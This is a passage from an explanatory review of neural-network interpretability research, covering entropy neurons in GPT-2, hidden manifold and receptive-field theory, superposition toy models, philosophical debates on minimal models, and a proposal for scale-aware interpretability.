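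Unequal weight lengths could explain the lower exponents in GPT-2. Suppose 50 weight vectors are all perpendicular, 45 with length 1 and five with length 3. Five eigenvalues are then nine times as large as the rest, and the formula applied to the top 25 gives 2.3, even though no two vectors point in similar directions. Entropy neurons have unusually long output vectors, and a longer output vector makes ablation more disruptive. A group of neurons selected for influence is therefore likely to include some with long vectors.

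The random groups had the same number of neurons as the rare-token groups, but the researchers did not match them for the length of their weight vectors. They could rescale every weight vector to length 1 and repeat the calculation. If the difference remained, it would show that influential neurons have more strongly related weights, which would be a more interesting result. It would still be a correlation, and Liu and colleagues write that the relationship between heavy tails and specialisation needs further investigation.

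### Follow-up research

No independent group appears to have repeated the rare-token ranking. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) addresses a related question about circuits, which are networks of components that perform a task together. It varies token frequency to test whether structural differences between circuits reflect real functional specialisation.

The evidence for confidence neurons is broader. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that ablating the top three of these neurons in GPT-2 Medium changed the entropy of the model's predictions much more than the loss, as expected if they act through LayerNorm. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons in models before and after post-training, the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. These neurons therefore cannot explain why the two versions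 of a model differ in confidence. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) examines whether entropy neurons also regulate how much a model copies from its context.

*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) refines the account of token-frequency neurons. It reports that a model represents overall token frequencies as a direction spread over many coordinates of its final state, and that these neurons push the state along it. If this is right, a neuron can strongly affect rare tokens without storing information about any of them.

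Individual neurons may also be the wrong unit of analysis. Sparse autoencoders are used to find features, which are combinations of neurons that may be easier to interpret. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) examined features in the first layer of GPT-2 Small that respond to a single token. About two thirds of them were for tokens ranked between the 1,000th and the 10,000th most common. Rarer tokens accounted for 28% of these features, compared with 53% of the features that respond to several tokens. The paper suggests that moderately common tokens are frequent enough to get their own features, while rare tokens have to share capacity.

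## What decides the content a unit specialises in

In the teacher-student setting, the teacher supplies the features, so the theory can't identify which features exist in language or photographs. To explain content, a theory has to derive the features from the data. Theorists have done this for simple artificial images, where the sharpness of the edges determines whether a unit responds to one small patch or to a wave across the whole image. Content is also harder to explain in larger networks, because a feature need not belong to any single unit.

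### Inputs with hidden structure

Real inputs occupy only a small part of the space available to them. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, but by published estimates it can vary in only about 14 independent ways. For the small colour photographs of CIFAR10, which consist of 3,072 numbers, the estimate is about 35. The hidden manifold model of Goldt and colleagues imitates this property. Each input starts as D latent coordinates c, which are independent Gaussian numbers. A fixed matrix F turns them into d numbers, and a nonlinear function f then acts on each of these:

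x = f(Fc/√D)

A teacher network computes the label from c, while the student receives only x. For a photograph, this would mean that the label depends on the pixels only through properties such as shape and pose.

Goldt and colleagues showed that the weighted sums in student and teacher are jointly Gaussian in large networks, provided that the student's weights do not align too closely with F. They call this the Gaussian equivalence property. It does not follow directly from the usual central limit theorem argument, because the components of x are correlated and not Gaussian. Given this property, the learning curve depends on f only through three averages over a standard Gaussian variable u: ⟨f(u)⟩, ⟨u f(u)⟩ and ⟨f(u)²⟩. For the sign function these are 0, about 0.80 and 1, so the student's sums behave as if 64% of each input's variance (0.80²) came from a linear function of c and the other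 36% were independent noise.

Hidden units still specialise in this model. Teacher and student weights act on different spaces, so R measures how strongly a student unit's sum varies with a teacher unit's. With 10,000 inputs, 100 latent coordinates and two hidden units in each network, all four values of R stay similar until about 10 examples per input. Each student unit then comes to follow one teacher unit.

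Before specialising, a student performs only as well as a network with a single hidden unit. Researchers can therefore look for specialisation in data that have no teacher by training networks of several widths and seeing when the wider ones start to perform better. On MNIST, CIFAR10 and a dataset of clothing images, the wider networks first matched the single-unit network and then improved on it, as in the hidden manifold model. This suggests that the additional units become useful late in training, but it does not show what they detect. In the hidden manifold model, the structure of the inputs affects how quickly and how well the student learns, but the teacher still determines what the student's units learn.

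### Edges and localised receptive fields

The pattern of a unit's incoming weights, laid out as an image, is its receptive field. Cells in early visual areas of the brain often have localised receptive fields, which cover only a small patch of the scene, and so do many units in the first layers of image classifiers. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, derived such fields without a teacher network. Their task was to tell apart two types of artificial image, one in which brightness varies over short distances and one in which it varies over longer distances. They made each image from a smooth Gaussian pattern z by passing every pixel through a saturating curve:

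x = erf(gz/√2)/Z

Z keeps the variance at 1. When the gain g is small, the image stays nearly Gaussian and looks blurred. When g is large, most pixels are close to one of two values, with sharp edges between light and dark regions.

A network with 100 hidden units learned to classify 28 × 28 images with more than 98% accuracy. About half of its units had localised receptive fields and detected the longer correlations. The others had weights that oscillated across the whole image and detected the shorter correlations. Ingrosso and Goldt measured localisation with the inverse participation ratio, Σw⁴/(Σw²)², which is 1 if a unit has a single non-zero weight and 1/784 if all its weights have the same magnitude.

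They then trained the same network on Gaussian images with exactly the same covariance. Accuracy fell slightly. The units again divided evenly into detectors of long and short correlations, but none became localised, and all their receptive fields were combinations of waves. Knowing that the hidden units had separated into two groups was therefore not enough to work out which features they had learned.

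A model with one hidden unit shows which statistic is responsible. In simplified form, its weights change as

dw/dt = c₂Cw + c₄ΔT[w, w, w]

where C is the covariance matrix, c₂ and c₄ are coefficients, and ΔT is the fourth-order cumulant. The cumulant is what remains of the average products of four pixels after subtracting everything that the covariance accounts for, so it is zero for Gaussian images. The images have the same statistics everywhere, and the eigenvectors of such a covariance matrix are waves. With only the first term, the weights settle on a few waves. With the second term, they become localised, and more so as g increases. When Ingrosso and Goldt deleted the second term, localisation disappeared at every gain they tried. The width of the receptive field also followed the width of the cumulant's leading component as they varied the correlation length.

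Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, narrowed the cause to a property of single pixels, the excess kurtosis

k = ⟨x⁴⟩/⟨x²⟩² − 3

It is zero for a Gaussian pixel and positive for one that occasionally takes extreme values. The lowest possible value is −2, for a pixel that is equally often +1 and −1. Lufkin and colleagues studied a single ReLU unit early in training. Let a be the correlation between a pixel and the unit's weighted sum, for images with longer correlations. For pixels of variance 1, the force that increases the pixel's weight is proportional to

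a − ka³/6

to third order in a. A second term limits the size of the weights and depends only on the covariance. If k is −2, a pixel with a correlation of 0.5 gets 8% more than its proportional share of growth, and a pixel with a correlation of 0.1 gets only 0.3% more. The patch of the image that the unit already follows best therefore grows fastest, until it dominates. If k is positive, the cubic term works against the strongest patch, and the weights spread out into a wave.

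Simulations agreed with this account. Across 30 sets of starting weights, the unit became localised when k was sufficiently negative and stayed spread out when k was positive, with very little variation between runs. For pixels of ±1, the theory predicted the exact position of the receptive field in 26 of 28 runs, but was far off in the other two. The statistics of these images are the same at every position, so while the data determine the type of feature, its location in the image is determined by the starting weights.

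However, the data alone do not determine which type of feature a unit learns. Independent component analysis, which searches for directions in which data are as far from Gaussian as possible, found localised features in images with k = 7.66, although the theory predicts that a network would not. When Lufkin and colleagues also trained the output weights of a ten-unit network, some units failed to become localised even though k was −1.17. Non-Gaussian data are also not enough to produce localised features. Lufkin and colleagues proved under mild conditions that the weights settle into waves for elliptical distributions (those whose contours of equal probability are ellipses), however heavy the tails.

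These results also show where the overlap theories stop working. In Ingrosso and Goldt's network with eight hidden units and 400 inputs, Gaussian equivalence predicted the test error accurately up to about 100 examples per input, then failed just as the weights began to localise. A localised unit sums a few strongly correlated pixels, so the total is no longer Gaussian. Ingrosso and Goldt conclude that the next step is to find order parameters that include higher-order statistics.

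Both papers are about artificial images, and the receptive fields they derive have no preferred orientation, unlike those of many cells in the visual cortex. Ingrosso and Goldt also point out that fully connected networks do not develop localised, repeated receptive fields on their own when trained to classify ordinary images. The theory explains what units specialise in for one simple setting, but it can't yet be used to work out the features of a photograph classifier, let alone those of a language model.

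### More features than neurons

Many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in a small network that compresses n feature values x into m numbers h and then reconstructs them:

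h = Wx and y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction in which the network stores one feature. Elhage and colleagues trained the network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When all the features were usually active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

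The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Its phase diagram, with axes for sparsity and the relative importance of the second feature, has three regions. In one, the network ignores the second feature. In another, it gives that feature the only dimension, and in the third it stores both features in superposition.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through a version that needs no training. Each of two features is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, and one dimension stores both as h = x₁ − x₂. Reading the first as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h) is correct unless both are active, when they cancel and both read as zero. The total squared error averages 2p², compared with p for storing only one feature and reading the other as zero. If p is 0.05, sharing the dimension reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.005. Storing only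 one is better above p = 1/2. This boundary is sharp even with two features because it is where the two schemes' losses cross, and it is not a phase transition in the thermodynamic sense.

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, studied the same type of network with 10,000 equally important and equally frequent features, of which 50 were active at a time on average. In narrow networks, the features split into a group with sizeable directions and a group with almost none, although nothing in the data distinguished them. As the width m increased, more features acquired directions, until at a critical width every feature had one. The order parameter, the fraction of features represented, reaches 1 without a jump, so they classify the transition as continuous.

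To estimate the critical width, they compared the cost of leaving a feature out with the cost of the interference it causes when stored. Leaving it out costs the same at any width, whereas interference decreases as 1/m. If E features are active on average, the two costs are comparable when m is of the order of

E ln(n/E)

or about 265 for these values, multiplied by a constant of order one. When Guo and colleagues varied E and rescaled the width in this way, the critical points fell together. Because n stayed at 10,000, this confirms where the change occurs but does not test whether it sharpens with size.

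When all features are equally frequent, chance determines which ones a narrow network stores. When some are more frequent than others, the network tends to store the frequent ones first and give them more space. The critical width is also larger in this case. This fits the suggestion that rare tokens have to share capacity in language models. But the toy model receives its list of features as input, so it explains which features get space but not where they come from.

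### What overlaps between neurons can miss

Suppose a network stores three features in two dimensions, in directions 120° apart. Its first neuron has weights of 1, −0.5 and −0.5 for the three features, and its second has weights of 0, 0.87 and −0.87. The two weight vectors have an inner product of zero, and each has a squared length of 1.5. A network whose two neurons each stored a different feature with a weight of 1.22 would have the same matrix of overlaps Q. Yet when only one feature is active, the first network can read back any of the three exactly, because the ReLU function removes the negative interference, while the other network can never store more than two.

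The overlaps R with known features distinguish these cases, but they can also mislead. If two neurons store features A and B separately, rotating both weight vectors by 45° turns each neuron into an equal mixture of the two, so by this measure neither has specialised. The rotation loses no information, because the opposite rotation would restore the original arrangement. Shi and colleagues point out that such neurons are polysemantic without superposition, because the feature directions are still at right angles. They therefore define superposition by the directions of features and by whether some decoder can read the features back, not by the responses of neurons.

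Whether such a rotation matters depends on the layer. The hidden layer in Elhage and colleagues' toy model has no activation function, so rotating W as a whole leaves the model's function unchanged. In a committee machine or the MLP layer of a transformer, the activation function acts on each neuron separately, so only swapping neurons is guaranteed to leave the function unchanged. This can encourage features to align with individual neurons. But *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that features cannot each have their own neuron if there are more features than neurons.

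Researchers therefore look for feature directions in trained networks with dictionary learning, which describes each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports features extracted this way from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The method looks for content in directions rather than neurons, but there is no teacher to provide a known answer to check the results against. Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A high score is thus weak evidence that the network uses those directions. They also distinguish the claim that a feature's value can be read from the activations from stronger claims, such as that its direction has been identified or that changing it alters behaviour in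 the expected way. Each of these claims needs its own experiment in a language model, whereas an R close to 1 is enough to identify the direction in the teacher-student setting.

### Whether leaving out details can explain

Philosophers of science disagree about whether a model that leaves out almost everything can explain a real system. Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, argue that it can, and that its explanatory power does not come from resembling the system. For example, chemically different fluids behave alike near their critical points. On this view, physicists explain the shared behaviour by showing that the chemical differences don't affect it. They do this with the renormalisation group, a method for finding which details still matter as a system is described more and more coarsely. The simplest system that shares the behaviour can then stand in for all the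 others.

*On "Minimal Model Explanations"* (Lange 2015) objects that this account does not explain why the model explains the fluid rather than the reverse, since both belong to the same class. Lange also argues that the account may reduce to the view it rejects, that a model explains through the features it shares with its target. *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation* (2018) adds that the renormalisation group cannot, at least by itself, answer the questions Batterman and Rice rely on it to answer.

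*Universality and Modeling Limiting Behaviors* defends a related position that is easier to apply to neural networks, namely that an idealised model can justifiably be used to explain a system if both are in the same universality class. A committee machine could explain a language model in this way only if their differences were irrelevant to the behaviour in question. There is reason to doubt this, because even among committee machines, replacing an S-shaped activation function with ReLU can turn a first-order transition into a continuous one, so the activation function is not always irrelevant.

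Gaussian equivalence is a better candidate for an explanation of this kind. It identifies a large class of inputs that give the same learning curves and specifies the three averages that define the class. But it discards some details, including sharp edges, and in Ingrosso and Goldt's experiments the edges determined whether the receptive fields were patches or waves.

Those who think interpretability needs the details mainly argue that someone auditing a model wants to know whether a particular unit detects A or B. If networks in the same class can contain either, the properties they share cannot explain why this network contains A. The argument seems correct, but it does not count against minimal models as explanations of why or when units separate. It only means that something that varies within the class, such as the data or the starting weights, has to explain what each unit detects.

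Physicists can reply that order parameters do describe what a network has learned. Overlaps with a teacher do this in committee machines and in Barbier and colleagues' wide networks. In Cui and colleagues' attention model, the order parameters show whether the head uses position or meaning, which is the kind of fact interpretability researchers look for. A theory that predicts these order parameters therefore predicts what a network learns as well as when it learns it.

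The reply is right about these models, but each of them comes with a list of candidates to compare the network against. For a trained language model, researchers have to find the candidates first. They identified the multigram circuit and the token-frequency neurons by intervening on particular components and checking particular predictions. Once such a component has been found, an order parameter could track it through training. The inverse participation ratio is a partial exception because it needs no teacher, but it shows only that a receptive field is localised, not what it responds to.

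### Scale-aware interpretability

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose using renormalisation to decide which details matter. In physics, each step of renormalisation begins with coarse-graining, which removes fine detail, for example by replacing each block of neighbouring atoms in a magnet with their average. Rescaling then adjusts the description so that it still gives the correct large-scale measurements. Repeating the step strengthens some interactions, called relevant, and weakens others, called irrelevant. After ten steps, an interaction that doubles each time is about 1,000 times stronger, and one that halves each time is about 1,000 times weaker.

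Greenspan and colleagues distinguish the coarse-graining that a network performs from the coarse-graining that an interpretability tool imposes. Their clearest example of a network doing this is the diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in stages. At high noise levels, only the overall composition is visible, and textures and edges appear as the noise decreases. Sparse autoencoders are an example of a tool doing it. One with a small dictionary might have a single feature for scientists, which splits into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer as the dictionary grows. Greenspan and colleagues propose matching the tool's resolution to the finest structure that the network has learned. Researchers could then state how much the discarded detail can affect the quantities they care about, or at least detect when it might.

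Greenspan and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the analogy. A magnet has a natural scale, the distance between atoms, and its atoms interact mainly with their neighbours. In a language model, it is unclear which components count as neighbours. Candidate scales include context length and the strength of correlations between activations, and different choices may lead to different descriptions. Greenspan and colleagues do not claim that networks are renormalisable in the strict sense used in physics. Their paper is a research agenda that aims for the guarantees in its title but does not establish them.

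Defining relevance will probably be the hardest part. Suppose two features are equally strong when active, but one is active on 1% of inputs and the other on one input in a million. The rare feature contributes 10,000 times less to the average squared activation, so a tool that ranks features by variance would discard it long before the other. If the rare feature triggers harmful behaviour, it is the one an auditor most needs to find. A coarse description that is accurate on average could therefore fail to give a worst-case guarantee.
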